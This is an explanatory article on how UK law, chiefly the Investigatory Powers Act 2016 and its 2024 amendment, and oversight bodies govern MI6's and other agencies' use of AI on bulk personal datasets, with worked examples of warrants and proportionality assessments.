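# UK law and oversight of AI and bulk data in the intelligence agencies, including MI6

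## MI6's legal powers, its bulk data and the 2016 warrant system

The Secret Intelligence Service (SIS), commonly called MI6, is the United Kingdom's foreign intelligence agency. Its sister agencies are MI5, which deals with threats inside the country, and GCHQ, which intercepts communications and helps defend British networks. Official papers call the three agencies the UK intelligence community (UKIC). Each keeps large collections of data about people, most of whom are of no interest to it, to help it find the few who are. The agencies now use artificial intelligence (AI) to help sort through this data.

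British law governs the intelligence agencies' use of AI mainly through its rules on data. Parliament has set detailed rules on when an agency may keep and search a large dataset, but it has passed no statute specifically on the agencies' use of AI. Most of the data rules are in the Investigatory Powers Act 2016 (the 2016 Act), which the Investigatory Powers (Amendment) Act 2024 (the 2024 Act) loosened in several places. MI6's basic powers predate both Acts.

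### What MI6 may lawfully do

The Intelligence Services Act 1994 gave MI6 its first statutory basis and gives it two functions. One is to obtain and provide information about the actions or intentions of people outside the British Islands (the United Kingdom, the Channel Islands and the Isle of Man). The other is to perform "other tasks" relating to such people, a phrase broad enough to include covert action. MI6 may exercise these functions only in the interests of national security or the country's economic well-being, or in support of preventing or detecting serious crime.

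The same Act makes the Chief of MI6 responsible for arrangements to ensure that the service obtains only the information it needs for its functions, and discloses information only for a short list of purposes. The Chief must also ensure that MI6 does nothing to further the interests of any British political party.

Spying abroad often involves acts that would be crimes or civil wrongs at home. Section 7 of the 1994 Act lets the Secretary of State, in practice the Foreign Secretary, authorise such acts overseas, which removes liability for them under UK law. The minister must be satisfied that the acts are necessary for MI6's functions, and that arrangements exist to limit them to what is necessary and keep their likely consequences reasonable. An authorisation can cover one act, a type of act or a whole operation, and it lasts six months unless the minister renews it. Since 2001, authorisations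 have also been able to cover acts carried out in Britain against equipment believed to be abroad. According to the 2017 annual report of the Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO), an authorisation protects officers who act in good faith and within its terms.

Section 7 does not require a judge's approval. An authorisation could cover copying a foreign database, for example, but the 2016 Act governs whether MI6 may then keep the copy and search it.

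SIS's web page *Oversight and law* lists the legislation that governs the agency's work: the 1994 Act, the 2016 Act with its 2024 amendment, and the Human Rights Act 1998. None of them is about AI. SIS's *Privacy Policy* explains that data protection law also applies, in a version for the intelligence services that includes a national security exemption. MI6's use of AI must therefore fit within Parliament's general rules on information, property and privacy.

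Three bodies oversee MI6 and the other intelligence agencies. The Investigatory Powers Commissioner, a serving or former senior judge, leads the office that approves and inspects the agencies' use of covert powers. The Intelligence and Security Committee, a group of nine MPs and peers, oversees their policy, spending, administration and operations. The Investigatory Powers Tribunal is the court that hears complaints and human-rights claims against them.

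### What is publicly known of MI6's use of AI

Nearly all public information about MI6's use of AI comes from what its chiefs have chosen to say. The fullest account is *Intelligence partnership helps the US and UK stay ahead*, a September 2024 Financial Times article by William Burns, then director of the CIA, and Richard Moore, then Chief of MI6. Burns and Moore (2024) wrote that their services were using AI, including generative AI (systems that produce text or other content), to summarise, generate ideas and help pick out key information "in a sea of data". They were also training AI to help protect and "red team" their own operations, which means attacking them as an adversary would to test whether they would stay secret. Cloud computing and partnerships with private companies supported the work.

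The article uses "we" to mean both services throughout, so it does not make clear whether MI6 does everything on the list. It also leaves unclear how far any of the work had progressed beyond a trial.

In an earlier speech in Prague, *Speech by Sir Richard Moore, head of SIS, 19 July 2023*, Moore (2023) said that MI6 teams used AI to supplement their own judgement of how people might act. He said they also used "AI and bulk data" to find and disrupt arms shipments bound for Russia's war in Ukraine. This is a direct official link between MI6's AI and its bulk holdings, but an imprecise one, because "bulk data" might mean the personal datasets that the 2016 Act regulates, intercepted communications, or shipping records that contain almost no personal data.

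Moore's successor, Blaise Metreweli, has taken the same position. In *Speech by Blaise Metreweli, Chief of SIS, 15 December 2025* (2025), she promised that MI6 would use AI "to augment, not replace, our human skills". A year later she called MI6 an early adopter of AI but warned of "potentially catastrophic risks" from it, according to the Associated Press's *British spy chief warns of AI's 'catastrophic risks' and cyber disruption ahead* (2026).

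Somewhat more independent evidence comes from David Anderson, a barrister and member of the House of Lords whom the government asked to review the 2016 Act. His team had detailed meetings with all three agencies and saw classified presentations. In *Independent review of the Investigatory Powers Act 2016*, Anderson (2023) described agencies and police forces under strain from the growing volume and variety of data. They needed more engineering work to support the same number of human analysts, and responded by automating more of the selection and preparation of data for human decision-makers. Anderson thought AI could help them keep up, provided that its use was necessary and proportionate and that the overseers could keep pace. His account covers the agencies and law enforcement together, so it is evidence about the sector more than about MI6 itself.

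Outsiders have mostly had to reason from these statements, in which the chiefs do not name a model, supplier or dataset, or give any error rates. The technology site TechSpot, reporting on the joint article, pointed out that generative AI tends to fabricate answers. This is a fair point about the technology, but TechSpot did not report any mistake at MI6. The claim that MI6 runs generative models on datasets about the general public is also an inference, though a natural one.

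### Bulk personal datasets and their disclosure in 2015

The legal term for the collections at issue is "bulk personal dataset". Under section 199 of the 2016 Act, an agency retains one when four things are true:

- it has obtained a set of information that includes personal data about a number of individuals;
- most of those individuals are not, and are unlikely to become, of interest to the agency;
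- the agency keeps the set, after a first look at the contents, for the purpose of its functions;
- it holds the set, or is going to hold it, electronically for analysis.

The government's usual examples of bulk personal datasets are the electoral roll, the telephone directory, and lists of people who hold a passport or a firearms licence. The definition depends on whether most of the people in a dataset are of interest to the agencies, not on its size. A long list of known members of a terrorist group would therefore fall outside it, but a much shorter list of hotel guests could qualify. The definition also covers data about people who have died.

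The public learned in March 2015 that the agencies kept such datasets, when the Intelligence and Security Committee published *Privacy and Security*, a report on the agencies' intrusive powers. MI6 had told the Committee that it increasingly used the datasets to identify people it believed it had an interest in. It also used them to find links between those people and the United Kingdom that it "might be able to exploit". Such datasets can help MI6 with its main business, recruiting agents abroad, by showing who is worth approaching and what connection might help start a conversation. GCHQ said it mainly used them to "enrich" information it had already obtained by other means.

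Until then the agencies had relied on their general statutory powers to obtain information, which for MI6 meant the 1994 Act. The Committee thought this authority was implicit at best and recommended that Parliament give the practice an explicit legal basis. In November 2014, according to IPCO, the Prime Minister had directed a predecessor of today's Commissioner to oversee how the agencies acquired, used, shared and deleted the datasets. The public could not have known about the practice or its oversight, and in 2016 the Tribunal held that the regime before the disclosure had breached the right to privacy.

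Parliament responded with Part 7 of the 2016 Act, which took effect in August 2018. The scale of the practice is still secret. Secrecy provisions prevented IPCO from publishing the number of datasets or how often the agencies accessed them, so it put those figures in a confidential annex to its report for 2017.

### How a Part 7 warrant works

An agency needs a warrant to retain or examine (search or analyse) a bulk personal dataset, and a single warrant can cover both. The 2024 Act added a lighter procedure, Part 7A, for datasets in which people can expect little or no privacy, and a separate one, Part 7B, for datasets that another body holds. Part 7 still covers the rest, apart from some data that an agency obtains under other warrants in the 2016 Act.

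When MI6 obtains a set of information that may qualify, a time limit starts before there is any warrant. Its Chief has three months to have the contents examined and decide whether to keep them, or six months if the set was created outside the United Kingdom, as much of what MI6 acquires presumably is.

If MI6 wants to keep the data, the Chief, or a Crown official on the Chief's behalf, applies to the Secretary of State. The application must describe the data and, if MI6 wants to examine it as well as store it, set out the "operational purposes" for doing so. These purposes come from a list that the heads of the agencies maintain and the Secretary of State approves. Each entry must be more detailed than a general ground such as national security. The Committee receives the list every three months, and the Prime Minister reviews it at least once a year.

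A warrant may specify every purpose on the list, so this constraint may not be tight. How much it narrows a search depends on how the agencies have worded the entries, which the public does not see.

A class warrant covers any dataset of the type it describes. Once MI6 has a class warrant for a certain kind of travel record, for example, it can add another dataset of that kind without applying to the minister again. A specific warrant covers one named dataset and, if its terms allow, later replacements for it.

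MI6 must seek a specific warrant where no class warrant fits or where the data is too sensitive for one. A class warrant cannot cover a dataset that includes health records or "protected data" (roughly, private information that goes beyond technical and identifying details). Nor can it cover a dataset if a substantial proportion is sensitive personal data, on matters such as ethnic origin, political opinions, religion or sexual life, or if the dataset raises "novel or contentious issues" that a minister and a judge ought to consider individually. Under the Act as Parliament passed it, each of these restrictions applies if the head of the agency "considers" that its condition is met, so the agency makes the first judgement about whether its own dataset needs individual scrutiny.

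The Secretary of State may issue either kind of warrant only if they consider it necessary for national security, for preventing or detecting serious crime, or for economic well-being so far as that is also relevant to national security. Under the 1994 Act, economic well-being is enough by itself, so MI6 can lawfully gather information for an economic reason that would not support a warrant to keep a bulk dataset.

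The minister must also consider the conduct proportionate to what the agency hopes to achieve. Most people in the dataset are by definition of no interest, so the minister has to weigh the intrusion on many people against a benefit that comes from a few. If the warrant allows the data to be examined, examination for each operational purpose must be necessary on the same grounds. The arrangements for storing the data and protecting it from unauthorised disclosure must also be satisfactory.

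Under the "double lock", the Secretary of State personally decides whether to issue the warrant, and a Judicial Commissioner, who is a serving or former senior judge, must approve that decision before the warrant takes effect. The judge reviews the minister's conclusions on necessity, proportionality and the operational purposes. The minister must also find the arrangements for storing the data satisfactory, but the judge is not required to review that conclusion.

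Liberty and other campaign groups objected to the standard of this review while the legislation was before Parliament. The Commissioner applies the principles of judicial review, under which a court ordinarily asks whether a decision was lawful and rational and does not make the decision afresh. The critics feared that judges would only check a minister's paperwork. Ministers replied that judges would still have real power to refuse, and the final Act also requires judges to consider the matter carefully enough to meet its general duties on privacy. A Commissioner who refuses must give written reasons. The Secretary of State can then ask the Investigatory Powers Commissioner to decide, unless that Commissioner was the one who refused.

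In urgent cases the minister can issue a specific warrant, but not a class warrant, before a Judicial Commissioner has approved the decision. As enacted, Part 7 gives the Commissioner three working days after the day of issue to approve the decision or refuse. If the Commissioner refuses, the warrant ends, and the Commissioner may order the data to be destroyed.

If a purpose of the warrant is to keep health records, the Secretary of State must find that "exceptional and compelling circumstances" make it necessary. A record counts as a health record only if a health professional made it, or had it made, in connection with a person's care, and the agency obtained it from a health professional, a health service body or someone acting for them. Medical details that MI6 got from another source would not meet this definition, but they would still count as sensitive personal data and could rule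 out a class warrant. If a dataset includes health records but keeping them is not a purpose of the warrant, the exceptional test does not apply. The application must still state that the dataset includes them, or estimate how likely that is.

Under the 2016 Act as Parliament passed it, a Part 7 warrant lasted six months. Section 3 of the 2024 Act extended this to 12 months for warrants issued or renewed from the day the section came into force, and the revised text of *Part 7 Bulk personal dataset warrants* gives the longer period. To be renewed, a warrant must again pass the necessity and proportionality tests and receive a Judicial Commissioner's approval. A minister and a judge therefore review a dataset that MI6 keeps for years half as often as they used to. Between renewals, the Secretary of State or a senior official must cancel a warrant that they consider no longer necessary or proportionate.

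**Limits on examination.** When a warrant authorises the examination of a dataset, the Secretary of State must ensure that arrangements are in force under which staff select data only for the operational purposes in the warrant, and only where the selection is necessary and proportionate in all the circumstances. For a specific warrant, the Secretary of State can attach conditions to searches of protected data that target someone known to be in the British Islands. A senior official must separately approve any search of protected data that is likely to turn up confidential communications between lawyers and clients. If that search targets someone known to be in the British Islands, the Secretary of State and a Judicial Commissioner must both approve it instead.

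Outside those special cases, Part 7 does not require a minister or a judge to approve individual searches. They approve the dataset and the purposes for searching it, and the agency's staff decide whether each search is necessary and proportionate, under internal arrangements that IPCO inspects. The same provisions on selecting data apply whether an analyst types a query or a program generates thousands.

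## The 2024 amendment and the machine-learning case for it

The 2016 Act originally required an agency to get a double-locked warrant to keep a telephone directory, just as it did for a database of passport holders. By 2023 the agencies wanted lighter rules for data that was already public, and the Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, had drawn up proposals. The government gave Anderson three months to examine them.

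Anderson wrote that in many cases his team could check an agency's complaint against a real example from operational staff, and that MI6's examples were the most striking. His public report describes them only in general terms, so outsiders cannot verify what they showed.

### The agencies' complaints about Part 7

One complaint was delay. At MI5, between 2018 and 2023, the median time from identifying a dataset to a judge's approval of a new warrant was over three months. Most of the effort went into the work surrounding the double lock rather than the lock itself, which the agencies called "reasonably efficient". Staff had to search each dataset, often by hand, for protected or sensitive data before they knew which kind of warrant it needed. They then had to keep it on specially built systems and record why examining it was necessary and proportionate. Anderson thought that for repetitive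 work these records could become a cut-and-paste exercise that gave people no meaningful extra privacy.

Machine learning made the problem worse. Models learn patterns from large numbers of examples, so developers need plenty of varied data. They also often swap one dataset for another to see which works better. Some standard training sets contain text from billions of web pages, far too much to search thoroughly for protected data. An agency's commercial partners could use such sets freely while the agency waited for a warrant. The delay could erase a new model's advantage over rivals or encourage developers to train it on too little data.

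The rules also discouraged the companies and data scientists the agencies wanted to work with. A company that supplied data might have to apply the Part 7 safeguards on top of ordinary data protection law, which made the agencies less appealing than almost any other customer. Because the safeguards apply only to intelligence agencies, asking a supplier to adopt them could also reveal who the customer was. Data scientists, whom the agencies struggle to recruit and keep, were reportedly "baffled and frustrated" at spending months on warrants for standard open-source training data.

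Anderson gave two examples of what such training can produce. GCHQ's researchers had used bulk personal datasets to build a model that searches for key words in English and a foreign language at the same time, so analysts can sort documents in languages they do not know. MI5 said datasets could help it develop tools to detect firearms in images. For MI6, he mentioned more modest automated tools that help officers find protected data in a dataset.

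Anderson also reported an argument about privacy, that when the agencies build a model they use the structure and attributes of the whole dataset rather than look for individual records of intelligence interest. This is a fair description of most training. It is less reassuring for a technique such as speaker identification, which he listed among those of significant potential value, because the finished model is built to pick out individuals.

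### Anderson's condition

Liberty and Privacy International, another campaign group, opposed any weakening of Part 7. They called its safeguards "minimal" and "wholly inadequate". Privacy International wanted stronger safeguards and said that no change in technology since 2016 had stopped Part 7 from meeting its objectives.

Anderson accepted that more sophisticated analysis could be a reason for tighter regulation, but he supported the change because he found the operational case compelling and expected the effect to be small. MI5 and MI6 estimated that about 20% of their existing datasets would qualify as low-privacy, and GCHQ estimated nearer 8%. Those shares may change, since Anderson noted that a lighter procedure would free staff to get more datasets authorised.

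His examples of likely low-privacy datasets were:

- news articles, academic papers and online encyclopaedias;
- audiobooks, podcasts and content derived from video-sharing platforms;
- public and official records, including company registers and trade data;
- data about how the internet's infrastructure operates.

Early discussions considered whether a dataset should qualify by meeting any one of several criteria, such as being publicly available. Anderson illustrated the danger with a hypothetical case in which someone hacks or leaks highly sensitive personal data and it ends up in a little-known corner of the dark web. The data would be publicly available, even though the people in it had not consented, no editor had reviewed it and few people knew about it. He concluded that the decision-maker should weigh all the criteria together.

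The agencies originally proposed to apply the low-privacy label themselves. Anderson made his support conditional on approval by a Judicial Commissioner, because an agency will always have an interest in putting a dataset under the lighter rules. To save time, a minister and a judge could approve whole classes of dataset under the double lock, and the agency would then notify a Judicial Commissioner of each dataset it added.

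Parliament kept the requirement for a Judicial Commissioner's agreement but gave the minister's role to the head of the agency, who approves a whole category under the 2024 Act. The agency has no statutory duty to notify the Commissioner of each addition. The Act therefore provides less political accountability and less routine notice than Anderson recommended.

### How Part 7A works

Section 2 of the *Investigatory Powers (Amendment) Act 2024* added Part 7A to the 2016 Act with effect from 14 October 2024. The Home Office published a draft code of practice for consultation the same day and encouraged the agencies to follow it at once. According to IPCO's *Annual Report of the Investigatory Powers Commissioner 2024* (2025), the Commissioner objected to this use of an unfinished code but accepted that the government had strong operational reasons for it. The final code appeared on 6 June 2025.

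The agency first applies the test in section 226A. A dataset qualifies if its nature is such that the people in it could have no reasonable expectation of privacy in the data, or only a low one. The wording comes from case law on Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life. The decision-maker must consider all the circumstances and, in particular, five factors. The final code, the Home Office's *Bulk personal datasets* (2025), illustrates each with a hypothetical example:

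- the nature of the data (a public telephone directory);
- how far the people in it made it public or consented to its publication (answers to a survey whose participants knew that the results would be published);
- if it has been published, how far an editor controlled it or the publisher followed professional standards (news articles);
- if it is public, how widely known it is (material disclosed and discussed in legal proceedings);
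- how far people have already used it in the public domain (a dataset that industry or universities use widely).

A dataset does not have to meet any of these to pass the test, and meeting one or more does not guarantee that it will.

The decision-maker may also consider which country the data comes from, which could matter a good deal to MI6. The Home Office says that some countries treat land or company ownership as public information, and that in some, people commonly access data on citizens' lives at scale. Public forums may offer such datasets free or for a price, and the code makes this relevant to the decision. This is hard to reconcile with Anderson's hypothetical leak, since people whose details are for sale on a forum may never have agreed to it. The code does require an agency that relies on the country of origin to justify doing so in the authorisation.

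The agency can then seek a category authorisation. Its head, or a Crown official acting for them, describes a type of dataset and concludes that any dataset of that type would meet the test. A Judicial Commissioner must approve that conclusion before the agency can rely on it. The description can refer to how the agency will use the data, such as for research and capability development (building and testing new tools), in which case the agency needs separate authorisation for any other use. An agency can obtain a category authorisation before it holds any such dataset.

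Every dataset also needs an individual authorisation, whether or not it falls within a category. The head of the agency or the official must consider that:

- the dataset meets the section 226A test;
- the authorisation is necessary for one of the agency's functions;
- keeping or examining the data is proportionate to the aim;
- arrangements approved by the Secretary of State are in force for storing the data and protecting it from unauthorised disclosure.

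If the dataset falls within an approved category, the agency can authorise keeping it without a judge's approval. Otherwise a Judicial Commissioner must approve the decision, but reviews only whether the dataset meets the privacy test. The agency alone decides whether keeping it is necessary and proportionate. The authorising official should normally be far enough outside the applicant's management line to be free of operational pressure, though the code allows exceptions if the official records the reasons.

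The Part 7A requirements are considerably lighter than those for a Part 7 warrant. No minister approves the individual dataset, and "any function" of the agency is a wider ground than those in Part 7. Part 7A also has no list of operational purposes. It has no equivalent of the special rules for protected data, on the reasoning that a low-privacy dataset should not contain such data.

Both kinds of authorisation last 12 months and can be renewed. Urgent cases work much as they do under Part 7, with a Judicial Commissioner deciding afterwards, but an urgent authorisation expires after five working days unless the agency renews it. If a category authorisation lapses, individual authorisations granted under it without a judge's approval run for up to three more months, which gives the agency time to seek approval for each dataset.

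Each agency head must report annually to the Secretary of State on the datasets authorised under Part 7A. The Secretary of State must report to the Intelligence and Security Committee, but only on the category authorisations that the agencies granted or renewed. The first reports could cover up to two years from October 2024. Part 7A does not require anyone to publish the reports.

### An example: recordings for a speech model

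Suppose MI6 wants to train a model to transcribe a language that commercial products handle badly. It downloads a large public collection of recordings from a university's website. The collection contains podcast episodes and recordings of volunteers reading sentences aloud. It is a bulk personal dataset because it identifies many of the speakers, and almost none of them are of interest to MI6.

The collection should easily meet the low-privacy test on the listed factors. The volunteers agreed to publication, the podcasters published their own voices, the university followed professional standards, and other researchers already use the collection. If a Judicial Commissioner has approved a category for published speech data used in capability development, an MI6 official can authorise the collection internally. Under that authorisation, MI6 may train its transcription model but may not search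 the recordings for a particular person's voice. If no category fits, MI6 must ask a Judicial Commissioner to approve the low-privacy label for this collection.

Some months later an analyst finds recordings of doctors talking to patients, which someone had added without the patients' knowledge. If MI6 concludes that the recordings do not meet the test, section 226D requires it to stop using them as soon as reasonably practicable and treats the authorisation for them as cancelled. MI6 then has a fresh period to examine the recordings, as if it had only just obtained them. It must remove them from the low-privacy dataset and either delete them or seek a Part 7 warrant. The rest of the collection can stay under Part 7A unless the discovery changes the assessment of the whole, in which case MI6 must cancel the authorisation.

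If MI6 wanted to keep the consultations, the special Part 7 test for health records would probably not apply, because MI6 got them from an unrelated university website. The consultations would still be sensitive personal data.

The Home Office accepts in the code that an agency may be unable to check every item in a very large dataset, and that very small amounts of data that is more private need not change the assessment of the whole dataset. An agency that suspects such data is present must say so in its application and explain any safeguards.

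Under section 226D, work done before the discovery remains lawful, and the code requires the agency to destroy "copies, extracts and summaries" of data it no longer needs. Neither section 226D nor the code's rules on destruction mentions a model already trained on the recordings. It is unclear whether such a model could count as a copy, extract or summary, which is important if it can reproduce parts of its training data.

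### The dispute over machine learning

The recordings in the transcription example pass the test because of how they became public. The more contentious question is whether data that would otherwise fail can pass because an agency wants it only to train models.

The Home Office's draft code, *Bulk Personal Datasets*, said that the use of the data may affect the assessment of people's expectation of privacy, and gave building and testing machine-learning models as its example. Data that would not routinely count as low-privacy might therefore come under Part 7A if capability development was its "sole use". An agency relying on this had to explain and justify it in the authorisation.

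Anderson thought the anticipated use of the data might be relevant, but he left the question open because the agencies did not put a developed case to him. His endorsement of a low-privacy regime therefore does not cover the machine-learning clause.

The statute gives the Home Office some support. Section 226A requires the decision-maker to consider all the circumstances, and Parliament expressly allowed agencies to define categories by use. Software that extracts general patterns from a recording may also intrude less on a person than an analyst who listens to it. But the test concerns the nature of the dataset and what people can expect "in relation to the data". All five listed factors concern the data and its history in public, not what the agency plans to do with it. A plan that people know nothing about can hardly change what they expect. The agency's intentions seem to fit more naturally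 under proportionality, but the judge does not review proportionality under Part 7A.

Privacy International objected that a rule of this kind belonged in legislation, where Parliament could debate it, rather than in a code. It also argued, in its *PI response to Home Office consultation on codes of practice*, that the low-privacy concept conflicted with longstanding principles of privacy law and lacked safeguards that the Convention requires. The group made 23 recommendations across three of the codes. The Internet Society, a non-profit that promotes an open internet, called the concept "unsafe" in its *Investigatory Powers (Amendment) Act 2024 Consultation Response to the Home Office* (2025).

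The Home Office replied in March 2025, in its response to the consultation on the codes under the *Investigatory Powers (Amendment) Act 2024*. On machine learning, it repeated that how a dataset is used is one of the relevant circumstances, and pointed to the existing requirement that agencies justify relying on that factor. Some respondents had asked it to rule out medical records, social media data, and hacked or leaked datasets. It refused, saying that each dataset needed its own assessment and that a list of exclusions would restrict the regime arbitrarily. It added that agencies should use Part 7 for particularly sensitive information. The Home Office explained the procedure but not why an agency's purpose should lower anyone's expectation of privacy.

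IPCO took a position between the two. It agreed that the use of data is relevant to the expectation of privacy, but denied that use for capability development or machine learning necessarily points to a low expectation. Depending on the model's purpose, it "might actually suggest the contrary". IPCO gave no examples, but the speech recordings provide one. Training a model to transcribe them reveals little about the speakers, but training one to recognise their voices or infer their ethnic origin from their accents might be more intrusive than anything the speakers expected when they agreed to publication.

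The final code did not adopt IPCO's qualification. Its three paragraphs on use are the same as the draft's, apart from tidier references to the Act. IPCO sent its report to the Prime Minister in July 2025, the month after the code appeared, and still said it would keep the matter under review.

The Home Office did change the rules on applying for a category. The draft required an agency to explain why the test applied to data it would add to the category. The final version requires it to explain why the test applies to the "types of datasets" concerned, having considered all the circumstances and with reference to the relevant statutory factors. This may help with another concern IPCO had raised, about how the agencies defined categories in some draft applications they showed it shortly before Part 7A began.

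The dispute will probably matter most in how categories are worded. The agencies must have regard to the code, but a Judicial Commissioner who shares IPCO's view can refuse a category that rests on machine learning alone. IPCO has also said that any category in this area must have "appropriate parameters". Once a Commissioner approves a category, however, the agency decides which datasets fit it, so a loosely worded category for training data could bring in datasets that no Commissioner has considered individually.

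### Part 7B: data that someone else holds

Part 7 applied only to datasets that an agency retained itself. If a company or another public body let MI6 search a database on its own systems, MI6 needed no Part 7 warrant, however sensitive the contents. IPCO reviewed this kind of access in 2019 and recommended that the government consider bringing it under IPCO's oversight. The 2024 Act loosened other rules through Part 7A, but it tightened these by adding Part 7B, which puts such access under IPCO's oversight and came fully into force on 25 April 2025.

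Part 7B applies when an agency arranges electronic access directly with the holder of a bulk personal dataset, and that access is not generally available to others. It could cover a private connection to a company's customer database, but not an ordinary web search. The agency may make an initial inspection to check whether the access would be suitable, but it needs a warrant under the full double lock to examine the dataset for its work. To keep a copy of data that is itself a bulk personal dataset, it also needs a Part 7 warrant or a Part 7A authorisation.

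The Home Office's *Intelligence Services use of Third Party Bulk Personal Datasets Code of Practice* (2025) includes separate safeguards for examining material about members of a legislature, legally privileged material, and journalists' confidential material and sources. Respondents to the consultation were concerned that companies might have gathered their data unlawfully. The Home Office answered that the holders have their own duties under data protection law and that the agencies must comply with the law when they examine the data, but it did not promise that an agency would check how a company had obtained its data.

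IPCO identified two practical difficulties. An agency may know little about a dataset it does not hold, so the minister and the judge considering its warrant application must assess necessity and proportionality with much less certainty about the contents. The holder may also update the dataset continually without telling the agency, as the Home Office acknowledged.

The other difficulty is auditing. IPCO said that recording an agency's access to someone else's system might often be technically impossible, or highly undesirable for operational security. If a company's servers logged MI6's searches, the company or anyone who hacked the servers could see whom MI6 was interested in. Without some record of those searches, though, an inspector would struggle to tell whether they were justified.

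## Rules on the AI analysis itself

A warrant or authorisation under the 2016 Act lets an agency hold and examine a dataset, but the Act has no specific rules for the software used to examine it. The limits on that software come mainly from data protection law, which has a wide national security exemption, and from IPCO, which has begun to ask about AI during its inspections.

### Data protection law

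The intelligence agencies follow Part 4 of the *Data Protection Act 2018* rather than the UK GDPR, the general data protection regime that most British organisations follow. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, explains in *Scope and key definitions* that Part 4 covers everything the three agencies do with personal data, for any purpose. It also covers companies that process data on their behalf, so a contractor that ran an AI model on MI6's instructions would have duties under it.

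Part 4 has six principles. An agency's processing must be lawful, fair and transparent, and its purposes must be specific and legitimate. The data must be relevant and not excessive, and accurate. The agency must protect the data and keep it no longer than necessary. Under section 86, how an agency obtained data affects whether using it is fair and transparent. Extra conditions apply to "sensitive processing", such as the use of data that reveals someone's religion or health. A model could trigger these conditions by inferring such facts from data that does not state them.

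Section 96, the rule closest to AI, bars an agency from taking a decision that significantly affects a person if it bases the decision "on entirely automated processing" of their data. The exceptions are decisions that the law requires or authorises, decisions the person has consented to, and some steps connected with contracts. If the agency relies on legal authority, section 97 requires it to tell the person, who can ask it to reconsider. Section 98 entitles people to learn, on request, the reasoning behind processing whose results the agency has applied to them.

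The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the older wording, "solely on automated processing", with the current phrase. It changed the rules more for organisations under the UK GDPR. The law firm Wiggin's *Automated Decision-Making* quotes the government describing the new general rules as a "more permissive framework". MI6 therefore faces a stricter rule on automated decisions than a bank does, at least on paper. The ICO is reviewing its *Guide to Intelligence Services Processing* because of the 2025 Act.

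Section 96 would rarely stop a tool that only sorts material for staff. If software ranks travellers and an analyst chooses whom to investigate, the decision is probably not "entirely" automated, even if the analyst nearly always follows the ranking. An agency might also argue that a warrant makes an automated decision "authorised by law". That argument seems weaker, because a warrant to examine data does not obviously permit the agency to decide something about a person.

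Section 110, the national security exemption, lifts most of these rules where national security requires it. It can remove every principle except lawfulness, and all the individual rights, including those on automated decisions. It can also remove the Information Commissioner's powers to issue notices and to enter and inspect premises. The agencies must still meet the conditions for lawful and sensitive processing, though MI6's statutory functions will often satisfy them. They must also still consider, before starting a new type of processing, how it will affect people's rights. That duty could matter for a new AI tool, but outsiders have little chance of finding out how well an agency has met it.

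In a factsheet, the UK government (2018) said the agencies could use the exemption only as far as necessary, for example to avoid tipping off a terrorist suspect. The ICO likewise warns them not to apply it "in a blanket manner". But a Cabinet minister or senior law officer can sign a certificate that counts as conclusive evidence that an exemption is required. According to the text of a 2024 certificate published by the ICO, the certificate can describe the data in general terms and cover future processing. People directly affected can appeal, but those who don't know a model has scored them are unlikely to try.

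**The gap in breach reporting.** Section 108 requires an agency to tell the Information Commissioner about a serious personal data breach, unless the breach also counts as a "relevant error" under the 2016 Act. IPCO oversees such errors, but it has no data protection functions and cannot use the Information Commissioner's enforcement powers. If a flaw in an AI tool gave unauthorised staff access to a bulk dataset, the Information Commissioner might never find out unless IPCO reported it. IPCO considers itself badly placed to do so because of the sensitivities involved, and says it cannot see the rationale for the exception. The 2024 Act requires telecommunications companies to report breaches involving communications data to both bodies, but it left the agencies' exception in place.

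### Which uses of AI interest IPCO

IPCO developed a formal "Scope of Interest in AI" in 2024 and published it in March 2025. A system may count as AI if it operates autonomously, adapts to new information, or generates outputs such as text, images or predictions. The definition covers tools an agency has built itself, off-the-shelf products, and AI features inside ordinary software.

The system must also have a connection with investigatory powers. IPCO is interested in AI that helps staff to:

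- apply to use a power;
- carry out activity that a warrant or authorisation allows;
- analyse the data they obtain;
- manage how they keep, share or delete it.

A drafting assistant that helps an officer write a warrant application could therefore fall within the scope even though it never accesses a bulk dataset, while one that drafts canteen menus would not.

IPCO mainly asks whether AI increases the number of people an authority can investigate, and whether it changes the intrusion on them or on others whose data the authority collects incidentally. Staff time has always limited how many people an agency can investigate, and a model can remove much of that limit without any change in the law. Automated searches are also fast enough that one can lead to the next before anyone has asked whether the next is justified. A model can also intrude more deeply by combining ordinary records into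 a revealing picture of someone's life.

The Scope guides what inspectors ask about. It does not ban any technique or set a minimum standard of accuracy.

### A proportionality test for a ranking tool

The Technology Advisory Panel sets out more detailed questions in its *AI Proportionality Assessment Aid* (2025). The 2016 Act created this group of experts to advise the Commissioner on changing technology and ways to reduce intrusion. The aid builds on a framework by Janjeva, Calder and Oswald (2023), who studied automated analytics and privacy for the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI. Muffy Calder also chairs the Panel. The aid divides a model's life into four stages: concept, development, operation and exploitation of the results.

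Suppose MI6 holds travel records on two million people and wants a model to rank them by how closely their journeys resemble those of known arms smugglers. An analyst would then look into the people near the top.

At the concept stage, the Panel wants to know how new the capability is and why AI suits the task better than fixed rules. MI6 would have to explain why past journeys predict future smuggling, since smugglers may change their routes after an arrest. It would also have to weigh the harm from each kind of error. If 100 of the two million are smugglers, and the model flags 90 of them along with 1% of everyone else, it flags about 20,000 innocent people. Fewer than one in 200 of those flagged would be a smuggler. That many errors might be tolerable if they led only to a brief check of existing records, but much less so if they led to surveillance.

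MI6 would need to identify unavoidable biases as well. If most known smugglers come from a few countries because MI6 has concentrated on those countries, the model may rank innocent people from the same places higher. Someone must be responsible for deciding when to retrain the model and who can change its settings. The Panel also raises a possible trade-off, in which more intrusion during training allows less later. For example, richer training data could reduce the number of innocent people the model flags.

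During development, the questions turn to the data:

- **Sensitivity and volume.** Travel records can reveal a pilgrimage or visits to a clinic. MI6 should ask whether it could remove such details or use fewer records, and how much of the data staff need to read.
- **Quality and fit.** The records used in training and testing should resemble those in live use. MI6 should know where they came from, and whether a "smuggler" label means a conviction or only a suspicion.
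- **Effects on particular groups.** The tool should not intrude more on a community with protected or sensitive characteristics for reasons unrelated to its purpose.
- **Security and suppliers.** MI6 needs rules on access and deletion. If it adapts a company's model, it should check whether data could leak back to the company.
- **Testing and training methods.** MI6 should justify its statistical measures and look for problems caused by manual changes or randomness in training.

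Once the tool is in use, the Panel considers whether it suits the particular operation. A model tested on air travel might perform badly on ferry records. MI6 could release 50 names at a time and stop when it had enough, which would spare people further down the list. The analyst needs to understand the results well enough to act on them and have time to check them properly, which would probably be impossible with a list of 20,000 names. The process should also withstand scrutiny as evidence.

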